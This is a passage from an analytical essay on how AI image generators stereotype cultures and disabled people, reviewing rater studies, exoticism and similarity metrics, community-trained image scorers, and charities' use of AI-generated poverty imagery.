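where Dₒ is the disagreement between raters and Dₑ the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. On the question of what was demeaning, the Ugandan group scored 0.09. Two people who each say yes to 60% of images at random will disagree about 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of them. An alpha of 0.09 lowers that only to about 44%. The Ugandan raters found a lot to object to, but they mostly didn't object to the same pictures, so the 60% would not tell a developer which images to fix.

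The published alpha for the Swiss group is 1.00 on both questions, but the formula gives 0/0. On each question, every rater gave the same answer for every image, so observed disagreement (Dₒ) and expected disagreement (Dₑ) are both zero. This agreement doesn't show whether the raters would have recognised an image without stereotypes.

Age, sex and place of residence may explain some of the disagreements. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one portrait demeaning, but the two men did not. In the South Korean group, only the youngest member objected to faces with double eyelids, which she connected with her country's harsh beauty standards. Each group had only three people, so replacing one of them can change a country's result.

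Comparisons between countries are weaker still, because each group rated only its own images. The gap between Nigeria's 3% and Uganda's 60% could come from differences in the images or in the raters. The researchers also noticed that similar prompts entered close together in the Gemini app gave suspiciously similar images, and they suspected that the app was reusing earlier work. If so, some of the similarity came from the app rather than the underlying model. The Swiss result is still useful because one group is enough to show that people can find a picture stereotyped without finding it demeaning, though it can't show how many Swiss people feel that way.

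*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) used larger panels, with at least 25 people in each of ten countries. The panels gave 10,911 ratings of 3,637 images from four generators, with three raters per image. Raters flagged 10% to 16% of images as stereotyped, depending on the generator, compared with 75% in *Back to the Communities*. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different generators and countries. The prompts in *CulturalFrames* described specific scenes, such as grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet at an Indian temple. The method probably also affected the result. Nayak and colleagues made one image per prompt and generator, and they acknowledge that raters can't easily spot a stereotype without seeing the pattern across several images.

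Their raters also gave each image an overall score, which correlated strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (0.68) but only weakly with the stereotype flags (−0.21). A developer who collects only overall scores will therefore learn little about stereotypes.

### Sombreros on the football pitch

Research on exoticism gives reasons to think that a flattering stereotype can be harmful, even though the Swiss group's reaction might suggest otherwise. Replacing Uganda's huts with something more attractive therefore might not solve the problem. *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (2024), which drew on the reactions of people from Indian communities to Stable Diffusion's images, introduced exoticism as a distinct harm of image generators. Its definition covers pictures that over-represent particular features of a culture, often at the expense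 of accurate detail, and doesn't require those features to be insulting.

Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a test in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*. If a prompt describes someone only as Mexican, a generator might add a sombrero because it has few other details to work from. If the prompt also describes the person as playing football, the sombrero should disappear. They define exoticism as the persistence of such features regardless of the other details in the prompt.

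They used Stable Diffusion XL to picture people from 16 countries cooking, working, shopping, hiking, flying, playing sports and being at home. Thirteen of the countries belong to the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania: India, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Ethiopia, Tunisia, Sudan, Libya, Venezuela, Colombia, Honduras and Mexico. The other three were the United States, Britain and Australia. The researchers then compared each picture with a baseline, such as "person from Mexico", for which the prompt gave no activity. A model called CLIP turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists a and b was

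s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A score near 1 means adding the activity hardly changed the picture. The average was 0.40 for the three rich countries and 0.74 for the other thirteen, which ranged from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. Papua New Guineans appeared shirtless with painted faces when cooking, buying groceries and sitting on a plane. Mexicans wore sombreros to play football and hike. Americans, by contrast, wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf. Ghosh and colleagues made only a few comparison images with DALL·E 3, because its free version couldn't produce them in bulk. One showed a Mexican at work in a sombrero.

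The pattern also appeared within rich countries. When the researchers added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans, the images showed people in feathered headdresses, even when the prompt asked for caps. A prompt for Americans in parliament produced people seated in a chamber, while one for Indigenous Americans in parliament produced people gathered around a fire. Within India, a Muslim surgeon operated in a religious skullcap and a Hindu surgeon in a surgical cap. A Brahmin professor, from the top of the caste hierarchy, sat in what looked like a classroom, while a Dalit professor taught outdoors with students on the ground. The researchers selected these images as telling examples and gave no scores for the comparisons.

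The similarity score has several weaknesses. It covers the whole picture, so it falls when either the background or the clothes change. It also doesn't measure whether sameness is accurate. White robes and turbans are common in Sudan, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, and a realistic set of pictures might show them in several activities. A generator that dressed Egyptians in a different wrong costume for each activity would score well. If CLIP is bad at distinguishing one Papua New Guinean scene from another, the scores will be too high. The researchers argue that CLIP adds no bias of its own because Stable Diffusion already uses it, but a shared weakness would not cancel out. The number of images is also unclear, since the main text gives 25 per prompt and an appendix gives two.

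The contrast between 0.40 and 0.74 also does not show a general divide between rich and poor countries. The researchers chose the United States, Britain and Australia because generators were already known to do well on them. Switzerland is richer than all three, yet its evaluators found a stereotype in every image.

### Whether admiring images correct a stereotype

A stereotype can be inaccurate or narrow without being negative, but the case for positive images assumes that negativity is what makes it wrong. Some of the pictures that Ghosh and colleagues collected, such as the Dalit professor, are negative. A sombrero or a feathered headdress, however, is hardly an insult, and many people who would ask for one admire it. It is still inaccurate to show someone hiking in one, and still narrow to show every Mexican with one.

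Even a careful and affectionate portrayal can become a stereotype when a generator repeats it out of context. Mexican evaluators in *Back to the Communities* complained of bright decorations that belong to the Day of the Dead, an autumn holiday, and blamed the influence of *Coco*, Pixar's 2017 film about it. In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) name *Coco* among films whose makers worked hard to capture the real look of a place. Both views can be right, because decorations that suit a film about the holiday are wrong for a school in March.

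An image generator can also produce beautiful images when it has learned little about its subject. *SoS* (2026) reports that one model, given prompts in languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Amharic, often made images that software described with words like "dreamlike" and "fantastical". Few viewers would call such images demeaning, but they would learn nothing about Ethiopia from one made from an Amharic prompt.

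If a foreigner will see only one picture of Uganda, the second Ugandan evaluator has good reason to prefer one that makes people want to visit. The Swiss group worried less because they felt their country had some control over how others saw it. But this argument for positive images is about their consequences, and a beautiful lake at sunset in every picture would leave Uganda as stereotyped as Switzerland. It also wouldn't satisfy the evaluator who wanted to see the houses of 2025.

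### One prompt, three rankings

In an example with invented figures, three generators each make ten pictures for the prompt "a home in Kampala". A housing survey finds that 50% of the city's households live in rented single rooms, 30% in bungalows, 15% in flats and 5% in villas.

The first generator produces ten pictures of villas with swimming pools. The second produces pictures of four rented rooms, three bungalows, two flats and a villa. The third produces nine of rented rooms on muddy lanes and one of a bungalow. Residents say which pictures are demeaning, and a checker looks for factual errors, such as cars driving on the right (Ugandans drive on the left). The stereotyping score is the largest amount by which any type of home exceeds its real share. Villas make up 100% of the first generator's pictures but 5% of real homes, so its score is 100 − 5 = 95 percentage points.

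| Set of ten pictures | Judged demeaning | Largest excess of one type | Free of factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villas | 0% | 95 points | 60% |
| Mixed homes | 20% | 5 points | 70% |
| Mostly rented rooms | 60% | 40 points | 100% |

Each of the three sets ranks first on one measure. The villas offend nobody, but they are the most stereotyped set and contain the most errors. The rented rooms are correct in every detail, but as a set they give a false idea of the city. A developer who worries mainly about complaints will choose the villas, and so replace one stereotype with a stronger one.

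Combining the scores requires choosing weights, which can't be determined by measurement. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, the equal-weight averages are 0.55 for the villas, 0.82 for the mixed homes and 0.67 for the rented rooms. The villas score highest if avoiding offence gets more than about 71% of the weight and the other two scores split the rest equally.

The ranking of real generators also depends on the score. In *CulturalFrames*, raters flagged the fewest stereotypes in images from Flux, but Flux was also the worst of the four models at matching the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-Image was the best. This may be because a generator that responds only partly to the word "Japanese" will produce fewer stereotypes about Japan and also fewer of the things the user asked for.

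Malakouti and colleagues found a similar trade-off with automatic scores. They asked language models what features to expect in a picture of an activity in a given country, then used software to list what each generated picture contained. Alignment is the share of expected features that appear in the picture, and hallucination is the share of the picture's features that match none of the expected ones. Exaggeration measures how much more strongly a picture shows a stereotyped feature than real photographs do. For 11 Global South countries, Flux had the lowest exaggeration of six generators (0.06), but also the lowest alignment (0.25) and the highest hallucination (0.63). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had the highest alignment (0.35) and the lowest hallucination (0.50), but tied for the highest exaggeration (0.12).

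Gemini ranks first on the combined score, which is the average of alignment, 1 − hallucination and 1 − exaggeration. Its exaggeration value is twice Flux's, but all the exaggeration values are small, so this lowers its combined score by only 0.02. The three terms are weighted equally, but in practice exaggeration hardly affects the ranking.

The combined score still correlated much better with ratings by people from the countries shown (0.47) than the usual measures of whether an image matches its prompt (0.15 or less). Simply asking GPT-4o to judge the pictures did as well, at 0.48. The usual measures also tended to be higher for exaggerated images. For "elephant ant man game", an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors, one of them gave a higher score to a picture with elephants in it. A developer who uses such a measure to choose among outputs may be selecting for stereotypes.

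The exaggeration score can also miss stereotypes, because it compares generated images with real photographs from Google searches. If most photographs of Switzerland on the web already show its tourist version, a generated image of a chalet is no more exaggerated than the average photograph, and it can score zero even if every Swiss evaluator would call it stereotyped.

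## Disability organisations that define and score their preferred portrayal

Three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, have chosen their own photographs instead of relying on a web search. Each assembled a Community Library of 400 real photographs that show its people as it would like others to see them. For each organisation, researchers then trained a Community Scorer, a model that predicts how the organisation's representative would rate a new AI-generated image.

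*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* introduced community scorers to measure preferred representation, which is how a community wants to be portrayed in visual media. A preference can't be factually wrong, but readers can ask whose preference it is and whether the score captures it.

Disabled people had reason to want different portrayals from image generators. For *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack (2024) held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who kept seeing the same reductive archetypes in the generated images. The lead of one Kenyan organisation later searched the web for better pictures of blind people and mostly found a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog.

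### Choosing 400 photographs

*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three organisations built their libraries. The first works with more than 3,000 blind and visually impaired learners in 250 Kenyan schools and colleges. The second represents about 600 Kenyans of short stature, and the third has over 7,500 American members, mainly families of people with dwarfism. Microsoft, where the researchers worked, paid the organisations. Each appointed a lead who spent three days a week on the project for three months.

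The leads first chose about ten pictures that represented their community well and explained each choice. They grouped their ideas into themes, as if laying out a magazine, and consulted members. They then collected photographs from donations, archives and new shoots, aiming for about 20 in each of 20 sub-themes. They recorded why they chose each photograph and marked up to five important people or objects in it. The researchers asked only for good examples because they did not want disabled people to spend time studying insulting ones.

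All three organisations chose work as a theme but wanted it shown differently. The American lead wanted people with dwarfism doing everyday jobs. The lead for Kenyans of short stature wanted politicians and other leaders, alongside bartenders and tea pickers, and the lead of the blind organisation included a DJ and a photographer. Even the two dwarfism organisations preferred different terms, "people of short stature" for the Kenyan one and "people with dwarfism" for the American one, so a single standard for disability would have gone against the preferences of at least one of them.

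### From blind students to a number

Many Kenyans believe that educating blind children matters little because they will have few job opportunities. The blind people's organisation therefore wants pictures of blind students in school and blind adults in careers. One of the first photographs its lead chose shows two smiling girls in school uniform, each using a digital braille device, in front of shelves of bulky braille books. He wrote that the photograph challenged the stereotype about educating girls and visually impaired learners.

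The lead's explanation then became part of the measure, because OpenAI's GPT-4o used it, along with the picture, to write a prompt for each photograph. He could edit the prompts. They therefore describe the purpose of a scene as well as its contents. One asks for a blind shop owner arranging products, "showcasing her entrepreneurship". The word "showcasing" appears in five of the ten example prompts the researchers published for this organisation.

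For each organisation, the researchers drew 100 prompts at random, spread evenly across the themes. They gave them to Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which made 300 images in total. The organisation's lead rated each image alongside its prompt, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The lead of the blind organisation wanted learners to have their hands in the right place on a device and to study alongside sighted classmates. He would rate such an image highly even if the braille device was imperfectly drawn.

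The researchers used these ratings to train Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model that accepts images and text. It takes an image x and a prompt p and gives a probability to each of the five possible ratings. Training reduces the average of

−log P(r | x, p),

where r is the rating the lead actually gave. The loss is small when the model gave that rating a high probability. The finished scorer returns a single digit with no explanation, so a user who sees a 2 can't tell whether the classroom, the hands or the device was at fault.

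Before the leads rated anything, the researchers removed images that left out the disability and the most offensive images, such as blind people in blindfolds and people with dwarfism who had pointed ears. They tried each prompt up to ten times to get an acceptable image. If none of the ten was acceptable, they used one anyway, provided it was not sexual or violent. This spared the leads from seeing many of the worst failures, but it also meant that the scorers were trained on few of them. The researchers do not claim that the scorers can detect extreme harm.

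### Agreement with the leads

For the test, the researchers wrote 40 simpler prompts about blindness and 40 about dwarfism, including "A blind cowboy riding on the plain" and "A politician with dwarfism at work". The same three generators made the images, and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of them per organisation.

The researchers compared the scores with the ratings using Kendall's tau and quadratic weighted kappa. Kendall's tau is the share of image pairs that the scorer and the lead put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa measures how far agreement on the ratings exceeds chance. It penalises each error by the square of its size, so confusing a 1 with a 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5.

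| Kendall's tau with the lead's ratings | Blind people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | People with dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without the ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore uses the CLIP model to measure how well an image matches its prompt. HPSv2 predicts which images people in general prefer. For LLaVAScore, the researchers asked a multimodal model to rate how well the image matches the prompt. None of the three was built to measure what a disability organisation wants. Phi-4 did no better than chance before it was trained on the leads' ratings, so the improvement came from those ratings.

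Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.50 means that the American scorer put 75% of pairs in the right order. The scorer for blind Kenyans ordered 61% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The scorers for the two dwarfism organisations had quadratic weighted kappas of 0.44 (United States) and 0.46 (Kenya), and the scorer for blind Kenyans had 0.24.

The Community Scorers had the highest tau in all three columns, but their lead over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons. The test therefore does not fully support the abstract's statement that the scorers align "significantly better" than other widely used metrics.

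Some of the agreement may also have little to do with representation. The researchers deliberately chose three generators of differing quality and used the same three for training and testing. A scorer could have learned to recognise images from the weakest generator and give them all low scores. Comparing scores with ratings for images from a single generator would show how much agreement remains without this effect.

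One organisation provided fewer than the planned 300 ratings, and the researchers found its scorer unreliable. This was probably not the blind organisation, whose lead supplied extra ratings and whose scorer took the longest to train. The blind organisation's scorer still did worst, and the researchers suggest this was because preferences about blindness were more varied and complex. The lead's own consistency also limits how well a scorer can match his ratings. When he rated some of the images again six months later, the two sets agreed with a kappa of 0.54. Some scores fell because he now noticed a blindfold or a cane that someone was using wrongly.

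### Using the scorers as filters

The researchers also tested keeping only images with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untrained Phi-4 let through 95–100% of the images, good or bad. The Community Scorers let through 20–50% of the images that the leads had rated 1 or 2, and 69–90% of those they had rated 4 or 5.

Suppose a generator makes 60 good images and 40 bad ones, and the filter passes 80% of the good and 35% of the bad. Users would then see 48 good images and 14 bad ones. The bad share would fall from 40% to 23%, but the filter would also reject 12 good images. That would help a service that can generate replacements cheaply, but the filter would still pass too many bad images to be used without other checks.

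A filter also scores images one at a time. If a classroom with three smiling students and a braille device always scores 5, a service that picks the highest-scoring image could show nearly the same classroom to everyone. The researchers say diversity needs a separate measure, which the scorers do not provide.

### A selection of true photographs

The photographs in the libraries show real people, which makes it tempting to treat them as evidence of how those people live. But a set of true photographs can still mislead if the choice of photographs favours some lives over others. Let a be the share of people in a community who have some feature, such as a job, and let k be how many times more likely a curator is to choose a person with the feature than one without it. The expected share in the library is

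ka / (ka + 1 − a).

A curator's moderate preference can turn a minority into a majority even when every picture is accurate. In an invented example, 20% of blind adults in a district have jobs. If a curator were five times as likely to choose someone with a job as someone without one, 56% of the blind adults in the image library would have jobs. If the curator were twenty times as likely, the share would be 83%.

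The organisations did not set out to take a representative sample. The blind people's organisation wants to persuade people that education can lead to a job, and photographs of graduates at work do that better than a sample would. The photographs are good evidence that blind people can do these jobs, but they don't show how many have them, so they could give the impression that blind Kenyans find work easily.

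The sub-themes also distort the proportions. The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of photographs in each so that no subject would dominate the training, but farming and the digital economy do not employ equal numbers of blind Kenyans. The leads could not always find enough pictures, and the blind organisation ended up with 13 of farming and 7 of the digital economy, partly because some photographs were easier to get than others.

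An organisation's work influences its choices too. The blind organisation promotes modern assistive technology, its lead helps to test such devices, and almost every photograph he chose for the education theme shows one in use. A parents' association or a farmers' cooperative might have chosen differently. The American lead avoided needing guardians' consent by asking adults to donate photographs from their own childhoods. This was sensible, but it means that some of the library's photographs of children were taken years ago.

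Selection doesn't always make a picture less accurate. The American lead had a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage, which could suggest that people were laughing at them. She recropped it to include the audience, who were also members of the community. Both versions were true, but the wider one gave a better account of the event.

A preferred representation doesn't have to be idealised. The American lead discussed photographs in which people of average height stare at someone with dwarfism. Thieme and colleagues asked whether AI images should show a future without the staring. She was open to that, but said she would feel validated if some images still showed it, even though one could "paint rainbows and unicorns". The lead for Kenyans of short stature praised one AI image for having "no additives or sugar coating". Both leads wanted some realism, much as PK-1 in the Pakistani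 workshop wanted electricity poles.

The selection becomes a problem when someone uses the scorer for a purpose the organisation did not intend. A journalist might need an illustration for an article about unemployment among blind graduates. The scorer takes the prompt into account, so it could in principle give a high score to a respectful picture of a man waiting outside an employment office. But it learned from prompts based on the organisation's own photographs, and few of those describe failure or hardship, so a low score might mean that the picture was demeaning or only that it was unlike anything in the library.

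### One person's ratings

In each organisation, the lead did all the rating. The researchers defend this by treating the lead as having authority to speak for the group, a model they take from Steve Coyne's work on annotation. They argue that the leads earned this authority by first building agreement within the community. The lead of the blind organisation held a workshop with 16 people and then visited urban and rural schools, consulting more than 50 people in all.

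An organisation can appoint a spokesperson, and an informed one may judge images better than a hundred strangers. The lead for Kenyans of short stature rated a picture of a person of short stature at a blackboard "bad", partly because someone could easily fall off the stepping stool and get hurt. The stools her members usually use fold up and have a second step. She also thought the person looked like a child in uniform. An anonymous rater would probably have missed the problem with the stool, and polling other members about it would have added little.

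The members at the Nairobi workshop were younger adults from the city with formal jobs. Some feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes, but they also recognised that leaving those people out would marginalise them. The lead proposed asking rural members and looking for a compromise. He warned that imposing a positive representation might limit people "in terms of their own identity". When he visited the countryside, he unexpectedly met many blind farmers, and he added farming to the library.

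The consultation worked well here because it corrected the lead's assumption and made up for the narrowness of the first workshop. But it covered only themes and photographs, and the lead later rated the 300 AI images alone. If 60% of members would give a picture of a blind farmer a 4 and 40% would give it a 2, a lead's rating of 4 would leave out the disagreement, and the scorer would learn to give every similar picture a 4. Averaging the members' ratings would at least lower the score to 3.2, and publishing them all would show the split.

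The American organisation, which has more than 7,500 members, consulted more narrowly. Its lead met five board members, then held an online meeting with 18 board members and committee chairs. The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature consulted 57 people, about a tenth of its membership, but none were elderly. Thieme and colleagues list the people missing from the American meetings, including the LGBTQ members' group and the coordinator for young adults.

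Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, studied how the same three organisations govern their data and found that the leads had the final say over what went into the datasets. They also report that when the American organisation publicly supported Black Lives Matter, some members attacked the decision online or filed formal complaints. Members who disagree that strongly about a public statement may also disagree about which pictures of them the public should see.

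The researchers' evidence for the single-rater design is the repeat test, which only measures whether the lead agrees with himself. He could be perfectly consistent and still disagree with most members. The researchers could check this by asking ten members, including some from groups that the consultation missed, to rate the same 30 images, which would take far less work than the library did. If the members largely agreed with the lead, the case for a single rater would be much stronger. If they didn't, the organisation could decide whether it wanted one scorer or several.

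*Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility* (2025) describes a different approach, in which 21 people with various disabilities and health conditions wrote and edited their own prompts on topics they chose and judged the results. Participants in a study like this don't have to speak for anyone else, but a developer still has to decide what to do when they disagree.

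Rating images is also hard for a blind organisation, because many of its members can't see them. The Kenyan lead judged composition and facial details by eye. Johnson and colleagues, who wrote checklists for cultural objects, read descriptions of the images aloud to their blind and low-vision participants in Britain. They also had each participant bring a sighted friend or relative. This let the participants apply their knowledge of canes and braille to images they couldn't see for themselves.

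### Judgements as written criteria

The checklists break a judgement into yes/no questions, whereas the Community Scorers give one overall number. When discussing an object, participants mostly considered whether it would work and whether someone might confuse it with something else. A guide cane therefore has to be about five feet long, with some white on it, a tip at the bottom and no crooked handle. It must not look like a wooden walking stick, which participants associated with sighted people.

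Johnson and colleagues applied the checklists by hand to 50 generated images of each object, ten from each of five models. Canes passed 40% of the time, South Indian drums 10% and electronic braille notetakers 8%. The checklists also identified specific errors. GPT-Image-1 drew half of its drums correctly, but most of the others had decorative patterns added to the body, a minor form of exoticism. Most of the other models left out the black disc in the middle of the drumhead. A developer could act on either finding, but a score of 2 would not distinguish between the two errors.

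An image must meet every criterion, so long checklists are hard to pass. If a picture of a braille notetaker had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of its nine criteria, it would meet all nine only about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). A trivial fault also counts as much as a serious one. The Kenyan lead could rate a good classroom scene highly despite a badly drawn braille device, but a picture of a notetaker fails the British checklist if the braille dots form impossible cells. That strictness suits pictures in an equipment catalogue better than pictures of school life.

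When GPT-4o was asked to write the criteria instead, it got some of them wrong. Its checklist required a braille notetaker to have a screen, which is no use to a blind person. It also required a red band on every guide cane, though red tape often signals that the user is deafblind. But its criteria for the sari from Kerala largely matched the participants'.

Even criteria that came from the community did not fully convey what its members meant once they were written down. One researcher had run the workshops, and a second, who had not attended them, applied the checklists to the same images. For guide canes, they agreed on only 64% of images, compared with the 60% agreement that rejecting every cane would have produced. They agreed 58% of the time on the criterion that the sari "must not contain heavy embellishments". The workshop participants had accepted a richly woven gold border and objected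 only to extra decoration on the body of the sari, but the second researcher took the rule to forbid all embellishment.

Better wording would fix that example. Other criteria depend on details that a picture can hardly show, such as whether a drum is made of jackwood or a game board of teak. People who own these objects know what they are made of, so they may see the right wood in a picture because they expect it.

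The checklists can also fail to record which accurate portrayal participants prefer. Braille notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, which emphasised the importance of touch and supported their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. The final checklist accepts both kinds because both are accurate. On a lead rating from 1 to 5, the braille keyboard could have scored 5 and the ordinary one 4.

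## Charity appeals and tourism promotion: images made to serve a purpose

The disability organisations in Kenya and the United States chose pictures of their own members. An aid charity usually publishes pictures of people who live far from its office, and it needs them to raise money. A tour company needs pictures that sell trips. A charity can gain from images that make a place look more desperate than it usually is, and a tour company from images that make it look more beautiful. An image generator can produce either kind in seconds.

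### Black doctors and white patients

In 2023, the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev tried to reverse a familiar scene in global health publicity, a white doctor caring for a suffering Black child. He worked with Patricia Kingori, a sociologist at Oxford, and Koen Peeters Grietens, an anthropologist in Antwerp. They gave the image generator Midjourney 5.1 prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". It could draw the doctors and the children separately, but almost never drew them together.

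Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white kids* (2023) gives the counts. In more than 350 images, the children were almost always Black, and Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of them. Of 150 HIV patients, 148 were Black. When the team asked for traditional African healers helping white children, 25 of the 152 results showed white men in beads and boldly printed clothes. Only one showed a Black healer with a white child, and the child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces.

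The Ethox Centre, a bioethics institute at Oxford, describes the results as hundreds of images of white saviours and Black suffering. The counts support the claim about Black suffering better than the one about white saviours. If 22 of 350 images had white doctors, about 94% had the Black doctors that the prompt asked for. However, Midjourney could not produce an image of a white child in need.

The HIV figure probably measures something else, because a prompt such as "HIV patient receiving care" doesn't mention race. Most people with HIV live in Africa, so a Black majority would be accurate, but 148 Black patients out of 150 leaves out nearly everyone else.

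Alenichev said he was not running a rigorous study. Image generators of that period often gave features to the wrong person in a scene, and the published counts include no comparison that would separate this error from bias. But if such mix-ups were the only cause, the right picture should have appeared by accident fairly often, and it appeared only once.

Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, had a similar problem with Midjourney when he wanted pictures of elderly Africans as fashion models. The prompt "elegant African man on the runway" produced pictures of poor people in tattered clothes. He got the pictures he wanted only after supplying about 40 photographs, including some of his parents and of fashion shows. The Ugandan entrepreneur Teddy Ruge wants Africans to add their own pictures to AI training data in general, "overwhelming the databases."

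Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, expect less from such repairs. They think better datasets would bring short-term comfort and distract from the millions of real photographs that the generators learned these scenes from, and from the history behind those photographs. They would rather invest in local photojournalism. The two proposals overlap, though, because local photojournalists' work would also end up in training data.

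### Poverty on request

A current generator would very probably produce a correct image of Black doctors treating white children. But charities still have to decide what to ask for, and many have asked for the old stereotyped images.

According to the 2024 commentary, AI images appeal to charities because they take minutes to make, require no consent form and can't expose a vulnerable person's identity. A photographer can cost thousands of dollars and needs days of preparation and permits. Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization (WHO) had all used AI images by then.

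One WHO image showed a Black child in dirty clothing, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". The WHO confirmed that the image came from Midjourney and said it had not wanted to expose real children to tobacco products or stigmatise them with language about starvation. That is a good reason not to photograph a real child, but it doesn't explain why the WHO used an image of a child in dirty clothing.

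*The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025) calls the new AI-generated pictures "poverty porn 2.0", after the established term for images that exploit suffering to attract attention or money. Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* reports that Alenichev told the Guardian the AI versions copy "the visual grammar of poverty", such as empty plates and cracked earth. He also found a large collection of them for sale. Benest (2025) writes in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped* that the sellers clearly label these pictures as AI-made, so they are not deceiving buyers. Benest finds this more alarming because it means there is a market for images that people know are invented.

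In March 2026, David Girling and Deborah Adesina published a University of East Anglia study of 171 AI images from 17 organisations. Nearly 70% of the images were made to look like photographs. Poverty was the most common theme (51 images), ahead of the environment (35) and human rights (32). The figures cover only the images the researchers collected, so they can't show what share of all charity images is now AI-generated.

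In *'We can see a savage'*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) also looked at how a model interprets existing photographs. They had Midjourney 6 write 20 captions for each of 100 pictures of human zoos, the exhibitions at which Europeans and Americans put colonised people on display. They then sorted the 2,000 captions by type of harm, and a caption could belong to several categories. They found cultural erasure, such as naming the wrong people or calling traditional dress "rags", in 54.5% of captions, and essentialism, which reduces a culture to a few supposedly fixed features, in 41.6%. They also found that 26.8% of captions infantilised the people shown, for example by describing adults as children, and 11.1% dehumanised them.

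These percentages depend on definitions broad enough for both "traditional" and "savages" to count as essentialism. The test also covered only captions, so it doesn't show how often Midjourney would draw such things. Its most useful result is that photographs of human zoos still gave the impression the organisers had intended. The organisers had posed their captives to look like people going about village life, and Midjourney often described the pictures as daily activity, a festival or a wedding. One caption for a photograph from Brussels in 1958, in which a white crowd feeds a Congolese girl behind a fence, suggested a scene of inclusivity. A generator trained on decades of charity appeals has also learned from pictures composed to make an impression.

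### Dignity, consent and truthfulness

Charities' rules about such pictures long predate image generators. After the Ethiopian famine of 1984–85, critics accused charities of repeating colonial stereotypes, and a 1989 European code warned against messages that oversimplify or dwell on the sensational. Dóchas, the Irish network of development organisations, adopted its Code of Conduct on Images and Messages in 2007. The code's illustrative guide covers the choice of pictures, informed consent and the protection of children.

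Bóthar's 2019 version of the *Code of Conduct on Images and Messages* requires all communications to be based on dignity, respect and truthfulness. It also calls for "a complete picture" of assistance, including what local people and organisations do for themselves. Dóchas' *Guide to Ethical Communications*, which replaced the code, adds that a charity's responsibility to do no harm continues after it has made the picture.

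These requirements tend to go together for a photograph, because a photographer who asks a woman's permission can also ask whether the picture is fair to her. Nobody poses for an AI image, so there is no one to ask for consent and no one's privacy to protect, but the other requirements remain. Truthfulness becomes harder to achieve, because a picture of a starving child who never existed is not evidence that any child is starving. The picture can also offend the dignity of the people it represents, none of whom had a chance to refuse.

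Codes have limited influence. *Post-humanitarianism* (Chouliaraki, 2010) cites surveys in which 60% of charities said they had become more sensitive in how they represented people, but the images of suffering they used had changed little in ten years.

### When positive images mislead

*Charity representations of distant others* (2024), however, describes a slow but steady move away from images of starving children towards what the researcher Bhati called "deliberate positivism", which favours active, self-reliant and often smiling people.

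Chouliaraki, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, argues that both the older and the positive styles of charity appeal fail. Her example of the older style is a 1961 Red Cross campaign showing a row of half-naked, emaciated people whose age and sex are hard to tell. Such pictures make viewers feel guilty, and guilty viewers may decide that the situation is hopeless or resent the charity for making them miserable. The positive style shows a particular person taking part in a project and presents one contribution as able to change that person's life.

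This hides need because viewers may conclude that someone is already taking care of the problem, or that children who look so much like their own can't be in need. The LSE, her university, concludes in a plainer account of the argument that "you almost couldn't see the need to donate".

Positive images also hide causes, which Chouliaraki lists as the politics of the world economy, charities' dealings with local regimes and the lack of local infrastructure. A photograph of a woman smiling beside a new well shows none of these, and it presents a gift as the solution. Chouliaraki adds that because the woman can't reciprocate, the gift leaves her indebted and the donors pleased with themselves. This criticism is more specific than Hall's warning that positive images leave in place the old opposition between good and bad versions of a group.

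The criticism that positive pictures don't show the causes of poverty applies equally to the negative pictures they replaced. Cracked earth makes hunger look like the result of bad weather, and a picture of an emaciated child shows no more about war or land ownership than one of a smiling child. One picture can rarely explain why people are poor, so the accompanying text has to explain the causes.

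The charge about need is stronger, but it applies only to images that leave the need out. Treating people with dignity doesn't require showing them as content. A farmer arguing with an official over a broken irrigation pump is both competent and in trouble, and an image of him would be closer to the complete picture the Irish code calls for. Chouliaraki's article interprets appeals without testing them on viewers, so it remains unclear how many people mistake a smile for the absence of need. She cites evidence that shocking images are still among the most effective at conveying urgency, which may be why charities that know the criticism still generate them.

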